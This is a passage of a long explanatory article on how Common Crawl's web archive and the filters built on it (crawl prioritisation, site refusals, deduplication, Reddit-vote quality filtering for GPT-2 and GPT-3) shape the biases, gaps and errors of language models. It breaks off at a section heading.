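# How Common Crawl's web data shapes the biases, gaps and errors of language models

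## What Common Crawl is and how its pages become training text

Common Crawl is a US nonprofit that copies pages from the public web and gives the copies away. Its archive, also called Common Crawl, is the largest free collection of its kind. Since about 2020 it has been one of the main sources of text for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn about language and the world mostly from the text their builders train them on. If that text slants against a group, leaves out a language or repeats a falsehood, the model may do the same. Whether it does depends on the steps that turn web pages into a chatbot's answers.

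Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, the year he left Google. In 2003 Google had bought Applied Semantics, which he co-founded. He left because he thought Google held so much data that it might become a "monopoly of innovation", according to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack's study based on interviews with Common Crawl's staff. Elbaz wanted small companies and researchers to have the kind of web data that only search engines could then afford to collect. He did not plan for it to be used to train AI. Around 2020 Common Crawl had one employee and Elbaz paid for everything. It now has about 18 staff, and his family's foundation is still the main funder.

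The organisation releases a new snapshot about once a month. Its crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds there, takes roughly two weeks to collect each one. According to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the crawler saved 2.20 billion pages between 6 and 19 November, from 41.2 million hosts (a host is one web server name, such as en.wikipedia.org). Some 768 million of the addresses were new to the archive, so about two thirds of the snapshot revisits old ones. Together, the snapshots hold more than 300 billion page captures, but they are still only a sample of the web. The main crawl engineer told Baack it is "absolutely not true" that the archive contains the entire web. The crawler takes only some pages from each site, and it favours sites that many others link to.

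The staff leave hate speech, pornography and other harmful material in the archive on purpose. Their director told Baack that, for example, a researcher couldn't measure how common hate speech is in some country if it had been deleted. The director thinks sorting should happen "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". Staff make an exception for spam and step in by hand when the crawler gets stuck in a web of junk pages, which could otherwise fill most of a snapshot. The policy makes sense for an archive, but it leaves model builders to deal with the harmful material. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 analysis that found a high prevalence of hate speech and sexually explicit content in the archive. Builders therefore train on filtered versions, so what a model learns depends as much on their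 filters as on the crawl.

### How a model picks up what its text contains

Training starts with pretraining, by far the largest stage. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Its prediction is a list of probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability. This process repeats over trillions of tokens, with no labels marking which sentences are true.

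A small invented example shows what follows from that. Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" occur 1,000 times in the training text. "Canberra" comes next 900 times and "Sydney", which is wrong, 100 times. Each time, the training procedure charges the model a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the actual next word. If the model gives "Canberra" probability p and "Sydney" 1 − p, the average penalty is

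−0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p),

and this is smallest when p = 0.9. The model does best by matching the proportions in the text, mistake included. Now let 500 websites republish one of the mistaken pages. The count becomes 900 to 600, and the best available prediction for "Sydney" jumps from 10% to 40%, although nobody has learned anything new about Australia.

Real models don't keep such a tally for each phrase. They use the same internal numbers in every context, so an encyclopedia article on Canberra's history also strengthens the right answer here, and a model may learn that reference works continue the sentence one way and careless blogs another. The example shows the direction of the effect but little about its size. When no page describes a certain village, a model asked about its mayor still gives every token a probability, based on pages about other villages and mayors, and can produce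 a fluent but made-up answer.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) describes such models as very likely to reproduce biased or unverified material from their training text. Developers then use model answers, human ratings and similar signals to teach the model to behave as an assistant and to avoid some outputs, a stage called post-training.

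### One page on its way through the filters

A small-town English-language newspaper's online report about a flood can serve as an example. Dataset builders use different methods and order the steps differently, but such a page usually becomes training text in roughly the following way.

The archive stores the page as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. Much of that code is menus, scripts and layout, so extraction software has to find the article. Common Crawl also supplies plain text files, but *DataComp-LM* (2024), a comparison of methods for building training sets, found that two other extraction tools each raised the resulting models' main benchmark score by at least 2.5 points over those files.

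Next, a small classifier predicts the page's language. A builder who wants an English dataset discards every page not identified as English, and this is often the largest single cut. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that, for one widely used English dataset, only 48% of the original documents remained after language identification. This step keeps the flood report but would discard the same report in Welsh.

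The next step is to apply heuristic filters, which are crude, hand-written rules. Some remove pages with too much repeated text, and others remove single lines, such as navigation buttons and social media counters. Some builders also drop any page that contains a word on a blocklist, as Google did for C4, its filtered version of one snapshot. The filters remove the "Share this" line from the flood report, and a blocklist could remove the whole report because of one swear word in a quotation from a resident.

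Perhaps forty other newspapers ran the same agency story. Deduplication removes the copies, often with a method called MinHash. The software breaks each page into short overlapping runs of words, turns each run into a number with a fixed formula, and keeps the smallest number. It repeats this with many different formulas. The more often two pages have the same smallest number, the more wording they share, and above a chosen threshold the software keeps only one of them. *DataComp-LM* says deduplication makes the data more varied and reduces memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce a training passage nearly word for word. Deduplication would also fix the Australian example, since it would reduce the 500 copies to one and return the ratio to nine to one. It would not help if the 500 sites had put the mistake in their own words. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, filtering and deduplication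 each removed roughly half of the documents left by earlier steps, and about one in eight of the original documents remained at the end.

Many builders add a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page by how closely it resembles texts they consider good, often Wikipedia articles or pages that Reddit users recommended. The builders choose the score a page needs to stay. Because the score measures only resemblance, a false page written like an encyclopedia can get through, while an accurate flood report in local dialect can be removed.

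Finally, the builder mixes the web text with code, scientific papers and other sources, and decides how often to draw on each. That frequency multiplies the counts in the Australian example. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mix in which the language model Beam trained on the English web text 1.51 times on average and on the multilingual web text 0.71 times. A sentence on an English page therefore had about twice the weight of a sentence on a page in another language, and there were also more English pages to begin with.

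Many developers skip most of this work and download a dataset that someone else has filtered. *OPEN-1B* (2026) uses two such datasets, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, and relies on their original filters. It does not remove near-duplicates between the two, so a page that appears in both can count twice. The new model also inherits the effects of any pages the original filters wrongly kept or dropped.

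### Who trains on the archive

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, made Common Crawl famous among AI developers. Two figures circulate for Common Crawl's share of its data, "more than 80%" and 60%, and both are right. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that 499 billion tokens of text were available, of which 410 billion, or 82%, were filtered Common Crawl. But OpenAI trained the model on only 300 billion tokens and deliberately drew more often on the sources it considered better. Common Crawl supplied 60% of the training text, about 180 billion tokens. On average, training used each available Common Crawl token 0.44 times and each Wikipedia token 3.4 times. The 60% figure is the better measure of Common Crawl's influence because it describes what the model actually trained on.

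Other developers followed. Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* reports that at least 64% of 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 were trained on the archive. People still quote that figure, though it is now three years old.

More recent evidence is good for models whose makers publish their training recipes. Common Crawl pages supply 4.51 trillion tokens, or 76.1%, of the main pretraining mix in *Olmo 3* (2025). Roughly 80% of the mix for *OPEN-1B* is web data, nearly all of it from the two ready-made sets, which are filtered Common Crawl. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a corpus that is about 70% Nemotron, a collection from the chip company NVIDIA. Nemotron includes large filtered Common Crawl sets but also code, mathematics and legal text, so Common Crawl's share of the corpus must be below 70%, by an unknown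 amount. In Beam's mix, web text of every kind makes up only 40%, while code and technical subjects take up most of the rest. Web pages may matter less to such a model, at least per token, but they are probably still its main source for how people talk about politics, history or each other.

Much less is known about how the leading companies use Common Crawl. Several run their own crawlers and could in principle do without the archive. The EU's AI Act now requires them to publish a summary of their training data, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, states that the data "includes text from Common Crawl". This is the clearest evidence that a leading company currently uses the archive. The same document also lists OpenAI's own crawler, partners' archives, user data and synthetic text, but gives no proportions. xAI's *Public Summary of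 Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) mentions a company crawler and "publicly available sources" but names no dataset. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* describes its crawler, ClaudeBot, and datasets that third parties have made openly available, a category that would cover Common Crawl.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, reviewed these filings in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It found that most providers say they use well-known datasets such as Common Crawl but not which version, so outsiders cannot look up which pages were involved. None listed the particular websites that its own crawler visits. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, adds that companies must report on the official form whether they used a type of source, but not how much of it, and that nobody audits the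 answers. It is therefore safe to say that some of the most capable models of 2026 train on Common Crawl, but any figure for its share of their training data would be a guess.

Common Crawl is also used to build image datasets. Baack notes that LAION-400M, a popular dataset for training image models, consists of images and captions that its makers found through Common Crawl pages.

### Three kinds of flaw and four claims

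Training data can have biases, gaps and errors, though people often call all three "bias". In the narrower sense, a bias is a systematic slant, where the text shows some people, opinions or ways of writing more often or more favorably than others. A gap is material that is missing or very thin, such as a language with a few thousand pages. An error is a statement that is false or makes no sense, such as one that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. A filter can in principle delete an error, but it cannot fill a gap, and deleting slanted pages may create a new gap if they were the only pages about their subject.

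Saying that Common Crawl "caused" a flaw in a chatbot involves four claims. Each needs its own evidence, and each can be true while the next is false.

| Claim | What would show it | Why the next claim may still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The material is in the archive | A search of the snapshots finds the pages | The builder's filters may remove them |
| It survived filtering | A search of the filtered training set finds them | There may be too few copies, or too low a mixing weight, to affect the model |
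| A model learned it | The base model produces it or rates it as likely; better still, a twin model trained without those pages does not | Post-training may suppress it |
| It affects a product's answers | Ordinary questions to the deployed chatbot bring it out | |

Working backwards from the last claim is no more reliable. A chatbot that repeats a propaganda story may have found it through a live web search or in pages the company's own crawler collected. With a model like Olmo 3, whose training text is public, anyone can test the second claim directly, and researchers can run experiments on the third. With GPT-6 Astra, outsiders can search the archive and question the finished product, but they have to infer the two steps in between.

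## Which web pages Common Crawl collects and which it misses

Filtering cannot restore a page that the crawler never fetched, so gaps in the crawl carry over into every dataset made from the archive. The main causes of these gaps are that the crawler can collect only a small part of the web and that a growing number of sites block it.

### How links set the crawler's priorities

In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) said that over 1 trillion pages were waiting for its crawler, several hundred times as many as one snapshot holds. For years, the staff found suitable addresses partly through lists that other companies donated. They told Baack that since 2017 they have relied almost entirely on harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a site from the rest of the web.

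To compute the score of a host x, take every other host y, count the links on the shortest path from y to x, and call that number d(y, x). The score is the sum of the reciprocals:

H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x)

A host's score rises by 1 for each host that links directly to it and by 1/2 for each host two links away. Hosts with no path to it add nothing. The score does not depend on the site's text or how many readers it has.

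Suppose a miniature web contains 1,001 hosts, among them a well-linked news site and the site of a small community group.

| Links on the shortest path | Hosts at that distance from the news site | They add | Hosts at that distance from the community site | They add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 700 | 350 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 33 | 500 | 167 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 457 | 114 |
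| Score | | 583 | | 304 |

The news site has 67 times as many direct links but less than twice the score, because even an obscure site is usually only a few links from everywhere else. If the news site adds a single link to the community site, every host that can reach the news site can reach the community site in one more step, and the community site's score rises to at least 360. The community site would need about 75 new links to gain as much from hosts that nobody links to, if each of those hosts had previously been four links away. A group whose members mostly link to each other can therefore have an active web presence and still rank low. Baack thinks this makes content from digitally marginalised communities less likely to enter the archive.

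The crawler gives every page on a site the site's score. A site with a high score is more likely to be in a crawl, and the crawler takes more of its pages. The crawler also favours pages that are new or not recently visited, and there is no fixed minimum score, so a low-ranked site can still get in. Staff chose harmonic centrality because they believe it keeps out spam better than other link measures, such as Google's PageRank, which gives more weight to links from important pages.

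### Link rank and page quality

Link rank is a poor guide to the pages that model builders want, although crawling lower-ranked pages may bring in more spam. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would reach such pages and bring in "more junk". In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) scored 3.01 million documents on 532,628 hosts, drawn from an early 2024 snapshot, with ten classifiers that builders use to select training text. Six rate general quality, and four detect a particular subject, such as science or medicine.

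Ostendorff, who works at Common Crawl, then simulated a crawler that could fetch only 10% of the pages. Visiting hosts in order of harmonic centrality found between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as visiting them in random order, depending on the classifier. A crawler given each host's exact share of high-scoring pages would have found 4.0 to 8.0 times as many. The centrality order also reached hosts under fewer top-level domains (endings such as .com or .uk), 223 compared with 422 for random order.

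"Quality" in these results means only a classifier's score, and the classifiers often disagree. DCLM, one of the most widely used, gave the typical non-English host a score of 0.29 and the typical English host 0.0005, although it was trained on English. A classifier from NVIDIA showed the opposite pattern, and pages that one classifier rated highly tended to get low scores from the other (a correlation of −0.46 across the same documents). The study is good evidence that link rank does not match what these classifiers select, but it cannot show whether the crawler misses the web's best writing.

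Ostendorff also used real crawls to compare how much of each host the crawler had fetched with the share of its fetched pages that passed a quality filter. Across 5.65 million hosts, the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.08), and the correlation was similarly weak in all six crawls tested. If unfetched pages are as good as the fetched ones from the same host, the early 2024 crawl left out about 58 million high-scoring pages whose addresses Common Crawl already had. Hosts under .uk account for 23% of these pages but only 6.1% of the hosts. Among the sites that Ostendorff could label by type, news publishers and scholarly repositories stood out for their missing pages, but about 80% of the missing pages were on sites without a label.

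The estimate depends heavily on its assumption, since a host's unfetched pages might be calendars or search results. Ostendorff attributes the mismatch to Common Crawl's purpose, which is to sample the web broadly for many kinds of user. The paper proposes fetching three pages from each host, scoring them, and fetching more from the hosts that score high. In simulation this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages as treating all hosts alike. However, the archive would then lack some of the pages that the classifiers scored low, so a builder who distrusts a classifier could no longer recover them from the raw crawl, as is possible now.

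### Sites that stay and sites that come and go

A site's rank changes slowly. Ostendorff found correlations of at least 0.85 between host rankings up to 15 months apart, so much the same sites keep their advantage from one crawl to the next. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, estimated how large this stable group is. The three, who also work at Common Crawl, treated the web as an urn from which each crawl draws a sample. In the simplest version, each crawl picks up a fraction c of the domains in the urn. A fraction α of all the domains then survives until the next crawl, and new ones replace the rest. The share of one crawl's domains that reappears t crawls later is

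c × α^t

If c were 0.8 and α were 0.9, which are invented values, 72% of the domains would reappear one crawl later and 23% twelve crawls later. The share would keep shrinking towards zero.

To test this, Paris and colleagues made a second estimate of c and α from the number of different domains that appear over consecutive crawls. If all domains came and went at the same rate, the two estimates would match, but for the crawls of 2020 to 2025 they clearly differed. They came much closer once the researchers divided the urn into a permanent core, which every crawl collects, and a shell of domains that come and go. The core makes up about 40% of the domains in the urn. Each crawl collects all of the core but only about 78% of the shell, so core domains make up about 46% of the domains in any one crawl (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.78)).

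The 40% is a share of the domains that the crawler's rules make eligible, not of the whole web. It also doesn't measure how much text each domain supplies, or whether the crawler fetches the same pages each time. Individual pages enter and leave the crawl in a different pattern from domains. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), 479 million of that month's 2.10 billion pages, or 23%, had addresses new to the archive.

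The rest were return visits. The crawler returns less and less often to pages that never seem to change, according to a Common Crawl (2026) note on measuring coverage. A local history page that is no longer updated may therefore be in the archive but absent from the latest snapshot. Someone who builds a dataset from only one snapshot, as Google did for C4, can miss such pages. Someone who combines dozens of snapshots will find them, but will also collect many copies of popular pages that the crawler fetches repeatedly.

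### Pages the crawler cannot read

Even on sites that allow it, the crawler misses some of what a visitor sees. It saves the HTML that the server sends but does not run JavaScript, the code that browsers run to complete a page. Search Engine Journal's *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI* (2026) points out that if a site loads its text with JavaScript, the archived pages lack that text. The crawler also rarely saves PDFs, the usual format for official reports and scholarly papers. Until March 2025 it cut off any page at 1 MiB, roughly a million characters of code and text. The limit is now 5 MiB.

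The crawler does not log in to websites, so it misses members' forums and private social media posts. Whether it captures a paywalled article depends on how the publisher blocks access. If the server sends only a preview until the reader logs in, the archive gets the preview. But some publishers send the whole article and use JavaScript to hide it from people without a subscription. The crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it saves the full text. For the same reason, it can miss free community sites that need JavaScript to load their content.

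### Sites that turn the crawler away

A site owner can keep out Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, with robots.txt, a text file that lists the parts of a site that crawlers should not visit. Two lines are enough to exclude CCBot from the whole site. Crawlers can ignore the file, but CCBot follows it. Common Crawl's July 2026 snapshot has only three records from bbc.com, according to Search Engine Journal, because the BBC's robots.txt excludes CCBot.

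Refusals rose sharply after OpenAI announced in August 2023 that sites could use robots.txt to block its crawler, GPTBot. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues examined the sites behind C4 and two other datasets made from Common Crawl. The share of the datasets' text that came from sites fully refusing at least one AI-related crawler rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. Among the sites that supplied the most text, that share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Many of these sites refused only some crawlers. Among C4's largest sources, sites refusing OpenAI held 25.9% of the text, while those refusing Common Crawl held 13.3%.

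In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) studied the text that FineWeb-Edu, a large set of educational pages, took from popular sites before 2024. They estimated that more than 20% of it came from domains that, by August 2025, refused Common Crawl access to those same pages. The dataset already contained this text, so the refusals affect later crawls. A model trained on both old and new snapshots can learn from a newspaper's 2019 articles but miss those from 2025.

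Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.5% of the million most visited websites refused Common Crawl in September 2025. More recent counts use different methods. Search Engine Journal reported in August 2026 that about 492,000 sites name Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, in robots.txt, and that about 95% of those sites block it. *What Does Common Crawl Mean for AI Citations?*, by the marketing firm BuzzStream, reports that 75% of leading news publishers block it. Growth in blocking may have slowed. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites an earlier study of popular sites that found a surge followed by a slower rise.

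Some sites block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, without their owners having chosen to. Since July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, has blocked AI crawlers by default on domains new to its service, and it classes CCBot as an AI bot. A web host can also reject the crawler at the server without changing robots.txt. In *Web Crawl Refusals* (2025), Ansar, Sperotto and Holz searched a snapshot from late 2023 for error pages that sites had sent instead of their content. About 800,000 sites, or 1.68% of the snapshot, had turned the crawler away even though their robots.txt files allowed it. More than half a million of these sites were on the servers of one hosting group, Newfold Digital, where a single rule blocked the crawler from all of them.

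### Which sites refuse most

Refusals are most common where link rank would otherwise favour a site. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that a quarter of the thousand most visited websites refused GPTBot in 2025, against about a tenth of the top million. Only 4% of shopping sites did so. Among 3,668 news outlets, the researchers compared refusals with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check:

| Outlets rated as | Share refusing GPTBot |
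|---|---|
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

These figures are for OpenAI's crawler, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern for Common Crawl's when they grouped sites by the politics of the people who share them. Sites that Democrats and Republicans share about equally refused it more often than strongly partisan ones, though there had been almost no difference in September 2022. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) also reports a contrast between reliable and unreliable outlets. Between September 2023 and May 2025, 27 reputable news sites switched from explicitly allowing an AI crawler to refusing it completely, compared with one misinformation site.

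It is harder to show that the refusals have changed training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared releases of FineWeb, a large filtered English dataset, from 2020 and 2025. The share of text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, and the share from strongly partisan domains rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. The partisan figures must be shares of the text from politically rated domains, since partisan sites do not make up a third of the web. Both changes are consistent with the refusals, but other things also changed in those five years, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that the refusals were the cause. They also looked for a fall in educational quality, but the share of FineWeb that a classifier scored as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% from 2022 on. A drop in careful news reporting could easily go unnoticed in that average.

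Some large publishers, including Le Monde and the Washington Post, refuse most AI crawlers but allow OpenAI's under licensing deals. OpenAI can therefore train on their articles, while a university team that depends on Common Crawl cannot. The absence of these articles from the archive mostly affects developers who can't afford licences.

### The dispute over removal requests

Blocking Common Crawl's crawler in robots.txt stops future visits but leaves earlier copies in the archive. Publishers who want those copies removed have to ask Common Crawl. In September 2025, Common Crawl began publishing a list of all the legal requests it had received, to inform users of the data. According to Search Engine Journal, the list includes the BBC, the Associated Press and hundreds of domains from the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' association.

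Two months later, in the Atlantic article *The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry's Dirty Work*, the journalist Alex Reisner accused Common Crawl of giving AI companies a "back door" to paywalled news. He also wrote that the organisation appeared to be lying to publishers. He had found articles from the New York Times and Danish publishers still in the archive after Common Crawl had agreed to remove them.

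Common Crawl replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), calling the accusation of lying untrue. It said its crawler does not log in to websites or go behind paywalls. Search Engine Land quoted its executive director, Rich Skrenta, as saying that staff respond promptly to requests and start a removal process that "reflects the technical design of our dataset". The two accounts of paywalls are partly compatible, because a crawler that never logs in can still receive a whole article if the publisher's server sends it to every visitor. Common Crawl did not explain in its reply why articles remained after it had agreed to remove them.

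The dispute continued into 2026, when the News/Media Alliance sent a letter demanding that Common Crawl stop collecting and storing its members' work. But even removing all of that work would have a limited effect on models, because developers have already downloaded the old snapshots and made datasets from them. C4, for example, would still contain the pages selected from a 2019 crawl.

Skrenta has also argued that losing a publisher matters little, because "whatever you're saying, other people are saying too, on other sites". That is plausible for an election result, which thousands of pages report, but much less so for a council meeting that only one local paper covered. Ostendorff's estimate suggests that the crawler already under-collects regional news.

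Reisner found that Common Crawl's public search tool wrongly reported "no captures" for more than 1,000 domains, according to the newsletter article *Common Crawl, LLM Training Data, and the Domain Authority Question*. Most belonged to publishers who had asked for removal. An empty search result for a newspaper is therefore weak evidence that its articles are missing from the archive, and a researcher who needs to be sure has to check the snapshot files.

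## Reddit votes as a test of quality in GPT-2 and GPT-3

Common Crawl saves billions of pages, far too many for people to read, so model builders need a quicker way to judge which ones are worth training on. In 2019 OpenAI chose votes on Reddit, a discussion site whose users post links and vote them up or down. At first the votes let OpenAI avoid Common Crawl altogether. A year later, OpenAI filtered Common Crawl for GPT-3 by comparing its pages with those that Reddit users had voted for.

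### How OpenAI built WebText

OpenAI announced GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in February 2019. The model needed a large and varied body of text. Common Crawl was an obvious source, but Radford, Wu and colleagues write in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that such archives have "significant data quality issues". The researchers Trinh and Le had earlier complained of many documents "whose content are mostly unintelligible", and OpenAI saw similar problems in its first experiments. Trinh and Le got their best results by training only on the pages that most resembled their test questions. OpenAI didn't want to do this because it meant deciding in advance which tasks the model was for.

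Instead, the team made its own collection, WebText. The team gathered 45 million links to other websites from all Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, which is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. A post starts with one point, so two more upvotes could be enough. The version used for GPT-2 left out links posted after December 2017. After the team removed duplicates and did some further cleaning, it contained slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. The team removed all Wikipedia pages because many tests of language models draw on Wikipedia, and a model trained on those pages would have an unfair advantage. It also filtered out nearly everything that was not in English.

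Radford and colleagues wrote that checking a full crawl by hand would be "exceptionally expensive". Reddit's users had already sorted the links for free, which *WebText Background*, in the documentation for OpenWebText2, a later public imitation of WebText, calls "decentralized curation by design". OpenAI treated the votes as a sign that people had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) claims that choosing links this way gave "higher data quality than other similar datasets, such as CommonCrawl".

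Reddit users can upvote a link because it is interesting or funny, even if it isn't true, and they can do so without opening the page. The three-point threshold was also the same in every forum, so an article that three members of a conspiracy forum liked qualified as easily as one that three physicists liked.

Reddit's voters were also unrepresentative of the public. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites 2016 figures showing that 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29. About 43% called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. OpenAI has not published WebText in full, so the researchers examined OpenWebText, which outsiders built by the same rule. Just 1% of its 311,000 web domains supply 75% of its documents. The BBC and the Guardian supply the most, at 1.5% each, followed by the Washington Post and the New York Times.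 As a test of quality, Reddit votes therefore strongly favour professional news in English, some of which Common Crawl can no longer collect because publishers such as the BBC now block its crawler.

### What the voters let through

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) carried out the first large audit of WebText in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They scored its documents with Perspective API, a widely used program that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it may drive people out of a discussion. They counted documents that scored 0.5 or more as toxic, which came to about 340,000 documents, or 4.3% of WebText.

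The figure for OpenWebText was only 2.1%, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of sexually explicit and offensive Reddit forums from WebText. Gehman and colleagues do not explain the difference. They compare both figures with an earlier estimate that 0.1% to 3% of online content is abusive or toxic, and WebText's figure is above that range. The estimates come from different methods, so WebText may not be worse than the web in general, but there is no sign that voting made it less toxic.

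The researchers also wanted to know where WebText's documents came from. WebText does not record web addresses, so they searched for its documents in OpenWebText, which does. They found at least 2.3 million, about 29% of WebText. For these, they could look up how reliable the news site was and which Reddit forums had linked to the page.

At least 272,000 of the matched documents came from news sites with low or mixed ratings for factual reliability. Gehman and colleagues give this as 12% of the matched documents that had a rating, but it is 12% of the whole overlap of about 2.3 million documents, so the share among rated news articles may be higher. At least 63,000 matched documents had appeared on forums that Reddit had banned or quarantined (a quarantine restricts access to a forum without closing it). At least 40,000 of WebText's documents had appeared on r/The_Donald, a quarantined forum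 for supporters of Donald Trump, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned.

These counts are lower bounds, because the researchers could not trace the other 71% of WebText and did not have ratings for every site. The r/The_Donald figure counts pages that were shared on that forum, whoever wrote them, and members could link to ordinary newspapers too. The 40,000 documents make up about 0.5% of WebText.

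The toxicity figure could be too high or too low. Perspective API tends to give high scores to harmless sentences that mention a minority, such as "I'm a gay man", and to text in African American English. It can also miss insults that contain no swearwords. Three of the researchers judged 100 OpenWebText documents themselves and found 88% agreement with the program. Because the toxic share is only 4.3%, a modest number of wrong scores could change it considerably.

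Finding toxic documents in the training text does not prove that GPT-2 learned from them, so Gehman and colleagues tested what several models write. They gave each model the first halves of about 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText and had it continue each one 25 times. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic openings, and GPT-3 did so for 50%. Ordinary use would probably produce toxic text less often, because the researchers deliberately included many toxic sentences. Their counts imply that at least a third of the non-toxic openings came from sentences that were toxic as a whole.

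A second experiment is better evidence that the training text matters. The researchers continued GPT-2's pretraining on selected documents from OpenWebText. The share of harmless openings with at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23% after extra training on non-toxic documents, and rose to 77% after extra training on toxic ones. Both runs started from the same model, so the choice of documents explains the difference.

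### How WebText became a filter for Common Crawl

OpenAI planned to train GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, far more than Reddit links could supply. WebText2, an enlarged version of WebText, held 19 billion. OpenAI therefore went back to Common Crawl and downloaded 45 terabytes of compressed text from 41 monthly crawls between 2016 and 2019. Brown and colleagues report that filtering left 570 gigabytes, a little over 1% of the original size.

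Reddit votes therefore shaped GPT-3 in two ways. WebText2 made up 4% of the available tokens but supplied 22% of the text the model trained on. The original WebText also helped determine which Common Crawl pages were used, and those pages supplied another 60%.

To choose those pages, OpenAI trained a quality classifier. Its positive examples were WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books, and its negative examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages. The software split each document into words, used a fixed formula to assign every word to a numbered slot, and counted the words in each slot. A method called logistic regression then gave each slot a weight. The score of a document is

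s = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the counts, w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, and b is a constant. The score always lies between 0 and 1. Words that are more common in the positive examples than in ordinary web pages raise it, and words with the opposite pattern lower it.

This kind of score cannot distinguish a true statement from a false one. "Canberra and not Sydney is the capital of Australia" contains the same words as "Sydney and not Canberra is the capital of Australia", so both get the same score. The negative examples were a sample of the archive, which includes careful and accurate pages, and were not chosen for being bad. A low score means a page looks more like the rest of the web than like a book, a Wikipedia article or a page that Reddit users liked.

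### The random rule for keeping a page

OpenAI could have set a minimum score and discarded everything below it. Instead it gave every page a random chance that depended on its score. For each page the software drew a random number X and kept the page if

X > 1 − s

The number came from np.random.pareto(α), a function in the software library NumPy. The setting α controls how quickly large numbers become rare. Brown and colleagues say they used α = 9.

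The chance of keeping a page follows from the function's probability density, which is α(1 + t)^(−α−1) for every t from 0 upwards. The probability that X is larger than some number x is the area under this curve to the right of x:

P(X > x) = ∫ₓ^∞ α(1 + t)^(−α−1) dt = (1 + x)^(−α)

The rule compares X with 1 − s, so x = 1 − s, and

P(keep) = (1 + 1 − s)^(−α) = (2 − s)^(−α)

NumPy's Pareto values start at 0. In most textbooks the distribution starts at 1, which would make X exceed 1 − s for any positive score, so the filter would keep everything. With NumPy's version and α = 9, the chances are as follows.

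| Score s | Calculation | Chance of keeping the page | Pages left from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2^(−9) | 0.2% | 195 |
| 0.5 | 1.5^(−9) | 2.6% | 2,601 |
| 0.9 | 1.1^(−9) | 42.4% | 42,410 |
| 1 | 1^(−9) | 100% | 100,000 |

A page with a score of 1 is 512 times as likely to be kept as a page with a score of 0. Even a page that scores 0.9 has less than an even chance of being kept. But pages with middling scores can make up much of the filtered data if there are enough of them. If a crawl had a million pages that scored 0.5 and 10,000 that scored 0.9, about 26,000 of the first group and about 4,200 of the second would remain.

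This was partly the purpose of the random draw. Brown and colleagues wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some that were unlike the positive examples, and they chose α to match the classifier's scores for WebText. They report that the method improved quality, as measured by the model's prediction error on several kinds of text from outside the training data, but they give no figures and do not name the texts.

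The rule may also have favoured pages that Common Crawl visits repeatedly. Brown and colleagues describe filtering for quality before removing duplicates. If OpenAI worked in that order, a page in ten of the 41 crawls had ten separate chances to pass the filter. With a score of 0.5, its probability of passing at least once would rise from 2.6% to 23%. A high link rank could therefore help a page pass the filter, even though the filter takes no account of links.

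### Which school newspapers scored high

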